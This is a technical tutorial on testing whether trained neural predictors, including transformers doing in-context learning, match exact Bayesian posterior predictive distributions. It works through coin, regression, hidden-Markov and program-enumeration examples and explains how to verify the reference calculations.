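# Benchmarking neural predictors against exact Bayesian posteriors

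## Predicting from examples when the prior is known

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the language model GPT-3 sees a few names, each followed by a nationality, and then "Marie Curie was", and assigns the highest probability to "Polish". One explanation is that such a network at least roughly follows Bayes' rule. On this account, it starts with a probability for each possible task, shifts probability towards the tasks that fit the examples, and uses the updated probabilities to predict what comes next.

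Checking that explanation requires a known right answer, and Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that natural text has none. Computing one would require a list of every kind of document people produce, how common each kind is, and how probable each string of words is within it. It is also hard to tell whether a large language model inferred an answer or memorised it. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data from a sampling program they wrote. The program fixes all the probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives a definite prediction for every input, which the researchers can compare with the network's prediction.

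### The experiment

A coin-tossing version, close to one that Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran, has all the essential parts:

1. Draw a bias θ, the coin's probability of heads, from a distribution chosen in advance.
2. Toss a coin with that bias a few hundred times and record the sequence.
3. Before each toss, take the network's probability for heads. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up.
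4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total loss, throw θ away, and start again with a new one.

Testing repeats the sampling with the weights frozen, so the network can learn about a new coin only from the tosses it is shown. The usual form of the experiment never reuses a sequence. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, for example, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) draw a fresh batch at every training step.

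The network never receives θ, and each sequence's θ is independent of the others. Training can therefore teach it only what all the sequences have in common, which is the kind of process that generates them and the distribution of its parameters. Feder and Urbanke measured how much learning that distribution reduces the loss. They trained one small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and another on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. On test coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which agrees to well within the sampling error of 0.015.

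Some vocabulary, which the rest of the discussion uses throughout. The *task prior* $p(\theta)$ is the probability distribution from which the hidden parameters of each training sequence come. The *likelihood* $p(c\mid\theta)$ is the probability of observations $c$ if the parameters are θ. The *prompt* is whatever the network has received, with its weights fixed, before it must predict the next item. Bayes' rule turns prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the distribution over this sequence's hidden parameters once the prompt is in:

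$$p(\theta\mid c)=\frac{p(c\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(c)},\qquad p(c)=\int p(c\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The network has to predict an observation $y$, though, and not θ. Averaging the predictions of all possible parameters, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the *posterior predictive distribution*:

$$p(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid\theta,c)\,p(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta .$$

If a coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, then after one head the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8, and the predictive probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the predictive probability is about 0.80, and it can go no higher because the prior contains no coin more likely to land heads. Under the uniform prior, the same ten heads give 11/12, or about 0.92. The *reference predictor* in a benchmark is the Bayesian predictor computed from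 the prior and likelihood that the experimenters wrote into their program.

### Why the best predictor is the Bayesian one

Bayes' rule enters training through the sampling, without being written into the procedure. Values of θ that make a prompt $c$ more probable generate sequences beginning with $c$ more often, so each value appears among those sequences in exact proportion to its posterior probability. The next item therefore follows $p(y\mid c)$. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

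Now suppose the network outputs probabilities $q(y\mid c)$. Its expected log loss on this prompt splits in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)\;=\;-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log p(y\mid c)\;+\;\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)} .$$

The first sum on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian, and it does not depend on the network. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative because $\log u\le u-1$, so the sum of $p\log(q/p)$ is at most the sum of $q-p$, which cannot exceed zero. The divergence is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. The posterior predictive distribution is therefore the unique minimiser on every prompt that the sampling program can produce.

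The most natural unit for the benchmark is *excess loss*, the network's expected loss minus the reference predictor's on the same prompts. By the equation above, excess loss under the task prior is the average divergence between the two predictions. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) conclude from this, in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, that when each training step uses a fresh dataset, there is nothing to overfit, so a genuine fall in the training loss always brings the network closer, on average, to the exact answer.

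Many regression experiments use squared error instead, and have the network output a single number $f$. For a fixed prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\mid c\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid c)+\big(f-\mathbb{E}[y\mid c]\big)^2 ,$$

and only the second term depends on $f$. The best output is the posterior mean of $y$. In linear regression that is the posterior mean of the coefficients applied to the new input. Squared error thus determines much less than log loss does: a network that minimises it has the right centre for its prediction, and its loss never required a spread.

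### One observation, worked through

The smallest useful example is a line through the origin with an unknown slope. Each sequence has its own slope $w$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Outputs follow $y=wx+\text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25. This is a one-dimensional version of widely used tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses eight coefficients and up to sixteen examples. Agarwal and colleagues use three coefficients and six examples. Both set the noise variance to 0.25.

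Suppose the prompt holds a single observation, $x=1$ and $y=1$. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

$$p(w\mid x{=}1,y{=}1)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{w^2}{2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{(1-w)^2}{2\times 0.25}\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{5}{2}(w-0.8)^2\Big),$$

a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 1/5 = 0.2. The observation alone would suggest a slope of 1. The prior, centred on 0, pulls it back by a fifth, since the data carry four times the prior's weight (1/0.25 against 1/1).

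For a second output at $x=1$, the predictive mean is also 0.8. The predictive variance is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, where 0.2 is the uncertainty about the slope and 0.25 is the noise in the new observation. At $x=2$, the mean would be 1.6 and the variance 4 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05. More examples would shrink the slope term, but the variance can't fall below 0.25. With an empty prompt, the prediction at $x=1$ has mean 0 and variance 1.25.

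These figures also describe the training data. Among sequences whose first pair is very near (1, 1) and whose second input is 1, the second output has mean 0.8 and variance 0.45. A predictor that fits the one observed point perfectly and predicts 1 has an expected squared error of 0.45 + 0.2² = 0.49. Predicting 0.8 reduces this to 0.45, so training favours the Bayesian answer by 0.04 on this prompt.

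The posterior in this example is a distribution over the slope $w$ of one sequence. In the literature on Bayesian neural networks, "posterior" usually means a distribution over the network's own weights, which represents uncertainty about what the network should have learned. The network that predicts here has one fixed set of weights and no distribution over them. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that their claim concerns the input-output function the transformer computes, and that they posit no posterior over its weights. The two meanings are easy to confuse in one experiment by Müller and colleagues, where the tasks are small neural networks with randomly drawn weights and a transformer predicts their outputs from examples. The posterior there is over the weights of the small network that generated the data, while the transformer's weights are still fixed.

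### Where the comparison came from

Two lines of research applied the argument to neural networks. Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, as a way of approximating Bayesian prediction by sampling, without computing a posterior. They illustrated this with a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward) with 20 memory cells, trained on sequences of ten coin tosses. Its memory states formed a lattice much like the grid of head and tail counts that an exact predictor would keep. A year later, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim more broadly, on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. They found the trained networks' behaviour virtually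 indistinguishable from the optimum.

Xie and colleagues started with language models. In their account, each document has a hidden concept that the model must infer to continue the document coherently, and the model makes the same inference when a prompt strings together examples of a task. They proved that, under certain conditions, the resulting predictions become optimal as the examples accumulate, and they built a synthetic dataset for the theory because real training text is too messy. Müller and colleagues applied the idea in the same year. If training a network on samples from a prior yields the corresponding posterior predictions, the network can replace calculations that are otherwise slow or intractable.

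Comparison with an exact or numerical Bayesian answer then became a regular method. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) applied it to a range of linear and non-linear regression problems. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) presents a rival description alongside the Bayesian one, in which the transformer runs a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent or ridge regression, on the examples in its prompt. The two descriptions need not conflict. In the example above, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) gives exactly the posterior mean, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, if the penalty equals the noise variance.

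### What the proof leaves open

Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits its training distribution perfectly. The proof above is just as idealised, because it identifies the best function of the prompt but doesn't show whether any trained network computes it. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, say that recovering the posterior predictive distribution exactly would require unlimited training data, a network able to represent that distribution, and training that finds the optimum.

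A network's architecture can prevent it from representing the exact posterior. Some transformers have no information about the position of items in their input, which suits problems where order is irrelevant. Attention, the operation that combines the items, takes weighted averages, and the average of five identical items is the same as the average of two. Such a network cannot count repetitions, as Müller and colleagues note in a 2024 paper, so it cannot represent a posterior that depends on the count, however long it trains.

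It is often hard to tell whether a predictor does poorly because of its capacity or its training. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each symbol stands for a hidden pair of values, under a secret code that changes from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the reference was 0.038 bits per symbol worse than a predictor that knew the true parameters. Two-layer transformers were worse than that predictor by 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs. Eight-layer transformers were 0.040 bits worse, but they had also trained on four times as many sequences.

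Training can also settle on a function other than the one that minimises the loss. Raventós and colleagues drew a limited set of regression vectors from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training. The task prior was therefore the uniform distribution over that set (the *finite task prior*), not the normal distribution the vectors came from (the *generating prior*). With up to about 64 vectors, the transformers matched the reference for the finite task prior. With many thousands, they came close to ridge regression, the reference for the generating prior, even though their training loss was higher than it could have been. Beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors, more training data from the same set moved them closer to ridge regression. The proof is correct about which function has the lowest loss in this experiment, but the networks trained on many thousands of vectors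 did not learn that function.

The posterior predictive distribution is undefined for prompts that the prior never produces, because it is the ratio $p(c,y)/p(c)$ and $p(c)=0$ for those prompts. They also contribute nothing to the training loss, so the objective doesn't constrain the network's output on them. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks, identical except for their random starting points, to label the input 0 as 0 and the input 1 as 1. All of them got both right but disagreed widely about the inputs in between. When the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that intermediate values occurred, the networks' answers there became much more predictable.

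If a prompt is possible but very improbable under the prior, the exact posterior is still well defined, though the network may have seen nothing similar in training. Müller and colleagues found that, as step-function data became less probable, a transformer went from tracking the exact posterior to something like copying the nearest example. Length can have the same effect. Ortega and colleagues warn that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises.

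A fair coin poses another problem for a predictor whose prior includes only the biases 0.2 and 0.8. Every sequence of its tosses has positive probability under that prior, so the reference is defined, and the network may well follow it closely. But the reference is proven to have the lowest expected loss only on average over coins drawn from the prior. On a fair coin, always predicting 0.5 gives a lower expected loss than either the reference or the network.

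## Exact references from formulas and enumeration

Every reference predictor is a ratio, $p(y\mid c)=p(c,y)/p(c)$, and most of the work is computing the denominator. This is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the prompt averaged over every task the prior allows. The average has a formula for a few convenient priors, and a computer can sum over the tasks if there are finitely many. Both methods are exact in principle, but careless arithmetic can still introduce errors.

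### Counting rules for coins and symbols

Suppose a coin's bias θ has a prior density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, which statisticians call Beta(a, b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. A sequence with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros has likelihood $\theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}$, so multiplying by the prior only raises the exponents, and the posterior is Beta(a + n₁, b + n₀). A prior that keeps its form in this way is *conjugate* to the likelihood. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), which gives the prediction

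$$p(1\mid c)=\frac{a+n_1}{a+b+n_1+n_0}.$$

Aswadi and colleagues use a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 ones. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior is Beta(6, 28), and the next toss is a one with probability 6/34, or about 0.176. This is higher than the raw frequency of 5/32, about 0.156, because the prior is equivalent to two extra tosses, a one and a zero.

This reference takes very little computation, since two counts summarise the whole prompt. It fails only if a program computes the marginal likelihoods directly. Under the uniform prior, Feder and Urbanke give the probability of a particular sequence of n tosses as $n_1!\,n_0!/(n+1)!$. For the prompt above that is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which causes no numerical problem. But 171! is too large for standard double-precision arithmetic, so the formula fails at 170 tosses unless the program uses logarithms of factorials.

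The Dirichlet distribution generalizes the Beta to an alphabet of d symbols. Under a uniform prior over the symbol probabilities, a symbol b that has appeared $m_b$ times in k observations has predictive probability $(m_b+1)/(k+d)$. The same rule covers Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the current one. If each current symbol has its own independent set of probabilities for what follows, the rule uses only the counts of symbols that have followed the current one. In a three-symbol chain where A has been followed four times by B, once by C and never by A, the prediction after the next A is 5/8 for B, 2/8 for C and 1/8 for A.

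Row-by-row counting fails once the rows share something unknown. Feder and Urbanke study chains of such rows, and their reference multiplies the probabilities of all the rows before averaging over the shared quantity. The order matters. Suppose two coins have the same bias, which is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the first coin lands heads. Averaging separately for each coin leaves the second coin's chance of heads at 0.5. Averaging jointly gives 0.68, because the first toss is evidence about the shared bias.

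### Gaussian regression

The one-observation example of the previous section, with its posterior mean of 0.8, extends to any number of coefficients and examples. Let the coefficient vector $w$ have independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ². Stack the inputs into a matrix $X$ and the outputs into a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

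$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert \mathbf{y}-Xw\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by −2σ² turns this into the squared error plus a penalty of σ²/τ² times the squared length of $w$, which is what ridge regression minimises. The expression is quadratic, so the posterior is normal and its peak is also its mean. Completing the square gives the mean and the covariance:

$$\hat w=\Big(X^\top X+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y},\qquad \Sigma=\sigma^2\Big(X^\top X+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

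For a new input $x$, the predictive mean is $\hat w^\top x$ and the predictive variance is $x^\top\Sigma x+\sigma^2$.

The penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance τ², and the division is easy to forget because many experiments set τ² = 1. If an experimenter scales eight coefficients down to a variance of 1/8 each and leaves the noise variance at 0.25, the correct penalty becomes 2. With one observation at x = 1, y = 1 (and the other inputs zero), the posterior mean of that coefficient is 1/3, whereas the penalty of 0.25 that was correct for τ² = 1 would give 0.8. The correct penalty also depends on the software's conventions. A ridge routine that averages the squared errors over n examples, instead of summing them as the formula above does, needs its penalty divided by n.

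A formula that gives the correct posterior mean can still give the wrong variance. In the appendix where Raventós and colleagues derive the ridge formula, both terms of the exponent lack the factor of ½. This doesn't affect the mean, which is all they need because they compare point predictions, but a posterior variance read off the same expression would be half the true value.

The peak of a posterior also generally differs from its mean. Under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp point at zero, the most probable coefficients are the lasso estimates, many of which are exactly zero. The reference for squared error is still the posterior mean, which is a different vector.

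Ridge regression requires solving one small linear system per prompt, eight by eight for eight coefficients. The penalty keeps the system solvable even when the prompt has fewer examples than coefficients. As the noise variance approaches zero, so does the penalty, and rounding errors grow.

### A finite list of tasks

Now replace the Gaussian prior with a list of M coefficient vectors, all equally likely. The integral over tasks becomes a sum, and Bayes' rule weights each vector by its likelihood:

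$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\ell_i}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\ell_i}},\qquad \ell_i=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2 .$$

Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It is the reference for the finite task prior.

This estimator can disagree sharply with ridge regression on the same prompt. A list containing only the slopes −1 and +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal prior. With noise variance 0.25, the observation (1, 1) fits the slope +1 perfectly and misses the slope −1 by 2. The log-likelihoods differ by 4/(2 × 0.25) = 8, so the odds favor +1 by e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1, and the posterior mean is 0.9993. The Gaussian prior gives 0.8. If the observation were (1, 3), the Gaussian estimate would rise to 2.4, while the list estimate could not exceed 1. The two predictors usually differ even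 on an empty prompt, because the list predictor starts from the average of its vectors, which is rarely zero. For 64 vectors with eight standard normal entries each, the expected squared length of that average is 0.125. The reference must therefore use the same list as training, because a fresh sample from the same generating prior defines a different predictor.

The exponentials can be too small for the computer to represent. The squared distance between two independent vectors of this kind averages 16, so each example adds about 16.25 to the squared error of a wrong task. After 15 examples, that task's ℓ is near −487 and its weight is around 10⁻²¹². Single-precision arithmetic, common on the hardware used to train networks, rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. This is harmless when the true task is on the list and has a sizeable weight. But researchers also test on vectors outside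 the list, and then every weight may round to zero, so normalizing the weights means dividing zero by zero.

The standard remedy is to subtract the largest log weight before exponentiating, in what programmers call the log-sum-exp trick:

$$\log\sum_i e^{\ell_i}=m+\log\sum_i e^{\ell_i-m},\qquad m=\max_i \ell_i .$$

Log weights of −1000, −1001 and −1008 all round to zero if exponentiated directly, even in double precision. Subtracting the largest log weight first changes them to 0, −1 and −8, which give posterior probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002. The largest weight is then always 1, so the sum can't be zero, and any weight that still rounds to zero is negligible.

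The amount of computation grows in proportion to M, the number of vectors in the list. With a running total of each task's squared error, each new example requires one pass through the vectors, and each prediction requires another. Raventós and colleagues use up to 2²⁰ vectors, about a million. With eight coefficients and 16 predictions, each test sequence then takes roughly 260 million multiplications, which is far more than ridge regression needs but easy for a graphics processor.

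### Several families at once

Sometimes the hidden parameters include the kind of task. Each sequence might come from one of several families, and the predictor doesn't know which. Write $\pi_f$ for the prior probability of family f, and $p_f$ for the probabilities its own reference gives. Then

$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_f \frac{\pi_f\,p_f(c)}{\sum_g \pi_g\,p_g(c)}\;p_f(y\mid c).$$

Each family's marginal likelihood determines the weight of its Bayesian prediction. If the family's reference already predicts one item at a time, the marginal likelihood takes no extra work, because it is the product of the probabilities the reference assigned to the items that occurred.

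The coins from the previous section make a good test. Family A contains only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, family B spreads the bias uniformly, and the families start out equally likely. After ten heads, A's marginal likelihood is ½(0.2¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.0537 and B's is 1/11 = 0.0909. Family B therefore has posterior probability 0.63, and the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.37 × 0.80 + 0.63 × 0.917 = 0.873. After a particular sequence of eight heads and two tails, A is more likely instead. Its marginal likelihood is 0.00336 against 0.00202 for B, so its posterior probability is 0.62. Family B also includes the bias 0.8, but its marginal likelihood is lower because it spreads its prior over many biases that fit this sequence badly.

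A common mistake is to drop constants from the likelihoods. A factor such as $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}$ cancels within one family with known noise, because it multiplies every task's likelihood equally, but it does not cancel between families with different noise variances, so omitting it distorts the weights. It is also wrong to replace a family's average likelihood with that of its best-fitting task, since this favours large families.

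Uncertainty about the family adds little to a predictor's loss. In an experiment with three equally likely families, Feder and Urbanke note that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor told the family by at most log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, however long the sequence is. This bound holds because the mixture gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that the right family gives it. The posterior may never settle on one family. Two of the three families can produce the same chains and stay ambiguous even with unlimited data, so a good predictor must also remain uncertain between them.

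The same sum can become very long. In Feder and Urbanke's task with a secret code, 16 labels stand for pairs made of one of two values and one of eight. The labels can be assigned to pairs in 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways. Renaming the values within a coordinate makes no difference, so dividing by 2! × 8! = 80,640 leaves 259,459,200 distinct codes. The Dirichlet formulas give the exact probability of the observed sequence under each code, and the reference averages over all the codes. By the argument used for the three families, not knowing the code adds at most log₂ 259,459,200, or about 28 bits, to the total loss. With two coordinates of eight values each, there would be about 4 × 10⁷⁹ codes, and no computer could finish the sum.

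### Hidden states

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from step to step and each observation depends on the current state. With S states there are Sᵗ possible histories after t steps, so listing them quickly becomes impractical. The forward recursion instead keeps one total for each state, the summed probability of all histories that end there, because the future depends only on the current state.

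Let $A_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state i to state j, let $B_j(x)$ be the probability that state j produces observation x, and let $b_t(j)$ be the probability of state j given the first t observations. Each step moves the probabilities forward and then updates them:

$$r_t(j)=\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)A_{ij},\qquad z_t=\sum_j r_t(j)B_j(x_t),\qquad b_t(j)=\frac{r_t(j)B_j(x_t)}{z_t}.$$

At the first step, $r_1$ is the prior over starting states. The normaliser $z_t$ is the predictive probability of the observed symbol $x_t$, and replacing $x_t$ with any other symbol gives the predictive probability of that symbol. Each step takes about S² multiplications. Dividing by $z_t$ at each step prevents the underflow that makes unnormalised versions fail on long sequences. The sum of the log $z_t$ is the log marginal likelihood.

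Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and swaps it for the other with probability 0.1 before each new toss. The first toss is equally likely to use either coin. After one head, the probability that the 0.8 coin was tossed is 0.8. Allowing for a swap reduces this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the probability of another head is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. An easy error is to forecast from the posterior $b_t$ without allowing for the swap, which gives 0.68, the correct forecast for a coin that is never swapped. After a second head the forecast rises to 0.701, but no run of heads can push it above 0.723, because a swap is always possible.

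The recursion assumes that the experimenter knows the transition and observation probabilities. If each sequence's probabilities come from a short list, the experimenter can run the recursion once per candidate and combine the results with the mixture formula. There is generally no comparable shortcut when they come from a continuous distribution, because the counts that made visible Markov chains easy now depend on a hidden path. Agarwal and colleagues include a hidden Markov task in their experiments.

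### Enumerating programs

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) takes enumeration much further. In its benchmark, F-ICL, the hidden task is a program for a tiny machine called F, which works on a tape of bits that starts with the input written on it. F's five instructions move a reading head left or right, flip the bit under it, and open or close a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1. The output is the bits on the stretch of tape the head has visited.

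Of the about 1.53 billion strings of 1 to 13 such instructions, only the 86 million with properly matched loop brackets are valid programs. The enumeration covers inputs of up to eight bits, with at most 1,024 steps per run.

The prior favours short programs. It is a bounded version of Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights every computable explanation by its brevity and which no computer can evaluate in full. A program of L instructions has weight $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is its length in bits in a code with six symbols (the five instructions and a stop mark). This length is (L + 1) log₂ 6 rounded up, which ranges from 6 bits for one instruction to 37 for thirteen. The programs are deterministic, so a program's likelihood is 1 if it reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. To predict the output for a new input, one takes the programs with likelihood 1 and, for each possible output,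 adds up the weights of those that produce it. This is the same as the finite-list estimator, but with unequal prior weights and a much longer list.

Two programs that fit the example 0 → 1 are `+`, which flips the bit and takes 6 bits to encode, and `[+]+`, which turns any single bit into 1 and takes 13. If they were the only candidates, flipping would be 2⁷ = 128 times as probable, so the reference would predict output 0 for input 1 with probability 128/129. A second example, 1 → 1, would rule out flipping, and the reference would predict 1 instead.

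The raw machine's blank tape is all zeros, so short programs can produce outputs full of zeros, and the first output bit is a 1 only 28% of the time. Ozelim and Zenil remove this asymmetry by adding one bit to every program, which determines whether the machine runs normally or with all zeros and ones swapped.

They scored language models on two tasks. In *induction*, the model sees inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In *continuation*, it sees part of an output and gives probabilities for 0, 1 or the end of the string. For both, the score starts from the average Jensen–Shannon divergence D between the model's distribution and the reference's, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that never exceeds 1 bit. Let $D_U$ be the average divergence of a "keystroke" predictor that presses 0, 1 or end at random, and $D_W$ that of the worst possible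 predictor. The score is then

$$1-\frac{D}{2D_U}\ \text{ if } D\le D_U,\qquad \frac12\cdot\frac{D_W-D}{D_W-D_U}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

averaged over the two tasks. The reference scores 1, random keystrokes ½ and the worst predictor 0.

Of 81 runs that exposed the necessary probabilities, covering 46 models, 78 scored below ½. Only gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reached ½, with a score of 0.51. Many low-scoring models still answered accurately. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 92% of the final induction answers right but scored 0.43, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% right but scored 0.33. OpenAI's recent models return probabilities only with extended reasoning switched off, so these results don't measure their performance with it on. The reference for the induction scores used programs of up to six instructions and penalised long running times. Recomputing it with all lengths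 up to 13 changed the most probable answer in only 2% of cases.

F-ICL measures how closely a model's predictions resemble those of one particular prior, so the low scores can't establish whether the language models are Bayesian. In the experiments described so far, the network trained on samples from the prior, so the reference was the optimum of its own training objective. Here Ozelim and Zenil chose the prior, and the language models trained on something else. The prompt mentions a fixed program but leaves out the machine, the length limit and the weights. A model could follow Bayes' rule perfectly from a different prior over programs and still score badly. The reference also depends on the machine. In theory, switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant, but Ozelim and Zenil point out that this constant may be as large as the 37 bits needed to encode their longest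 programs.

The selection of test tasks weakens even that comparison. The continuation tasks include equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight bits, although the prior favours shorter ones. The reference does not account for this selection, so it gives an average probability of 0.37 to the string ending after one bit and 0.82 to it ending after two, although neither can happen in these tasks. Disagreement about endings makes up 89% of the continuation divergence. With endings left out, 69 of 80 runs are still farther from the reference than random keystrokes are, so the general result holds. However, leaving out endings changes the ranking of the models, which then has almost no correlation with their ranking on the full measure.

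### Checking a reference

A bug in the reference can look like a failure of the network, so the reference needs its own tests. The most direct test uses the sampling program and no formula. If we draw a million coins from the uniform prior and toss each one 33 times, about 30,000 sequences will have exactly five ones in the first 32 tosses, because every count from 0 to 32 is equally likely. The last toss should be a one in 17.6% of those sequences, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. A reference program that mistakenly returned the raw frequency, 15.6%, would be off by nine standard errors.

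For regression, simulation can also test the spread. The squared errors, each divided by the predictive variance, should average 1. In the one-observation example, mistakenly halving the posterior variance would shrink the predictive variance from 0.45 to 0.35 and raise the average to about 1.29.

Another test relies on the reference being optimal. If a network beats it by more than sampling error, there is a mistake. Deliberately altered references are also useful comparisons. Halving the ridge penalty in the one-observation example raises the expected squared error from 0.45 to about 0.46. Detecting a difference that small at three standard errors takes roughly 1,700 sequences if both predictors are tested on the same ones, and about 76,000 for each predictor if they aren't. For this reason, Feder and Urbanke take differences within each sequence before averaging. The test has limited power,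 though, because a slightly wrong reference may still beat every predictor it is compared with.

It is also valid only for test sequences drawn from the prior, as the fair coin example in the previous section showed. F-ICL gives a more extreme example. On its selected continuation tasks, the reference's average loss is 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random keystrokes, and 39 of 80 model runs predict the actual outputs better than the reference does. This results from the choice of tasks, not from an error in the enumeration.

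Special cases with known answers catch many of the remaining mistakes:

- With an empty prompt, every reference must return the prior's own prediction.
- A list containing one task must always predict from that task, and a very long list drawn from a Gaussian should come close to ridge regression on short prompts.
- In the coin-swapping model, a swap probability of 0 must reproduce the 0.68 of the fixed coin, and a swap probability of ½ must give 0.5 after any prompt.
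- For short sequences, the forward recursion must agree with a brute-force sum over all histories.
- The product of successive predictions must equal the marginal likelihood. Under the uniform prior, two heads have probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, which matches 2!/3!.

For larger calculations, a second implementation is worth writing. Ozelim and Zenil wrote a plain Python version of their machine and compared it with the fast version on all programs of length five and all 511 inputs. The number of programs producing each output matched exactly. Before release, they also recomputed the stored answers with separate code and found two errors in the program that built the dataset, neither of which had shown up in any measure of accuracy.

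## Squared error and agreement between predictors

Once the reference has passed its tests, there are two ways to score a network against it. One compares their losses on the outcomes that actually occurred. The other ignores the outcomes and compares the predictions with each other. Write $f$ for the network's prediction on a prompt, $m$ for the reference's and $y$ for the outcome. The *excess squared error* Δ and the *mean squared agreement* A are

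$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(m-y)^2\big],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m)^2\big].$$

Agreement in this sense is a distance, so a value of zero means identical predictions.

### When the two are equal

Writing $f-y$ as $(f-m)+(m-y)$ and squaring gives

$$\Delta=A+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m)(m-y)\big].$$

For a given prompt, $f-m$ is a fixed number. If the test prompts come from the prior that defines the reference, $m$ is the mean of $y$ given the prompt, so $m-y$ averages to zero. The cross term therefore vanishes on every prompt, and Δ = A.

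Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use this identity to split a network's error into a "Bayes gap", which is A, and a "posterior variance", which no network can remove. They measure error against the noise-free value of the function, which lowers both predictors' losses by the noise variance and leaves Δ unchanged.

In the earlier one-observation regression example (slope variance 1, noise variance 0.25, both inputs 1), the reference predicts 0.8 times the observed output $y_1$. Suppose a network ignores the prior and repeats $y_1$, as least squares would. The predictions differ by $0.2\,y_1$, and $y_1$ has variance 1.25, so A = 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05. The network's error is the difference between two independent noise terms, so its expected squared error is 0.50. The reference's expected squared error is 0.45, so Δ is also 0.05.

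The argument applies to each prompt separately, so experimenters can select test prompts by anything visible in the prompt, such as its length or the size of its inputs. They can also change the distribution of the inputs without changing the posterior for a given prompt, provided that the tasks and the noise stay the same and the inputs carry no information about the task. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for a simplified transformer that averages its examples, such a change alters the Bayes gap at most in proportion to the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. The argument doesn't cover selection by the hidden slope, which changes the mean of $y$ given the prompt.

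### When they separate

If every test sequence has a slope of 2, the reference still predicts $0.8\,y_1$, which now averages 1.6 and is too low. Its expected squared error is 0.57, of which 0.16 comes from this bias, 0.16 from the noise in $y_1$ and 0.25 from the noise in the new output. The network that repeats $y_1$ still scores 0.50, so Δ = −0.07. Yet the two predictions are now farther apart than before, with A = 0.04 × 4.25 = 0.17. Adding the cross term, −0.24, to A gives Δ.

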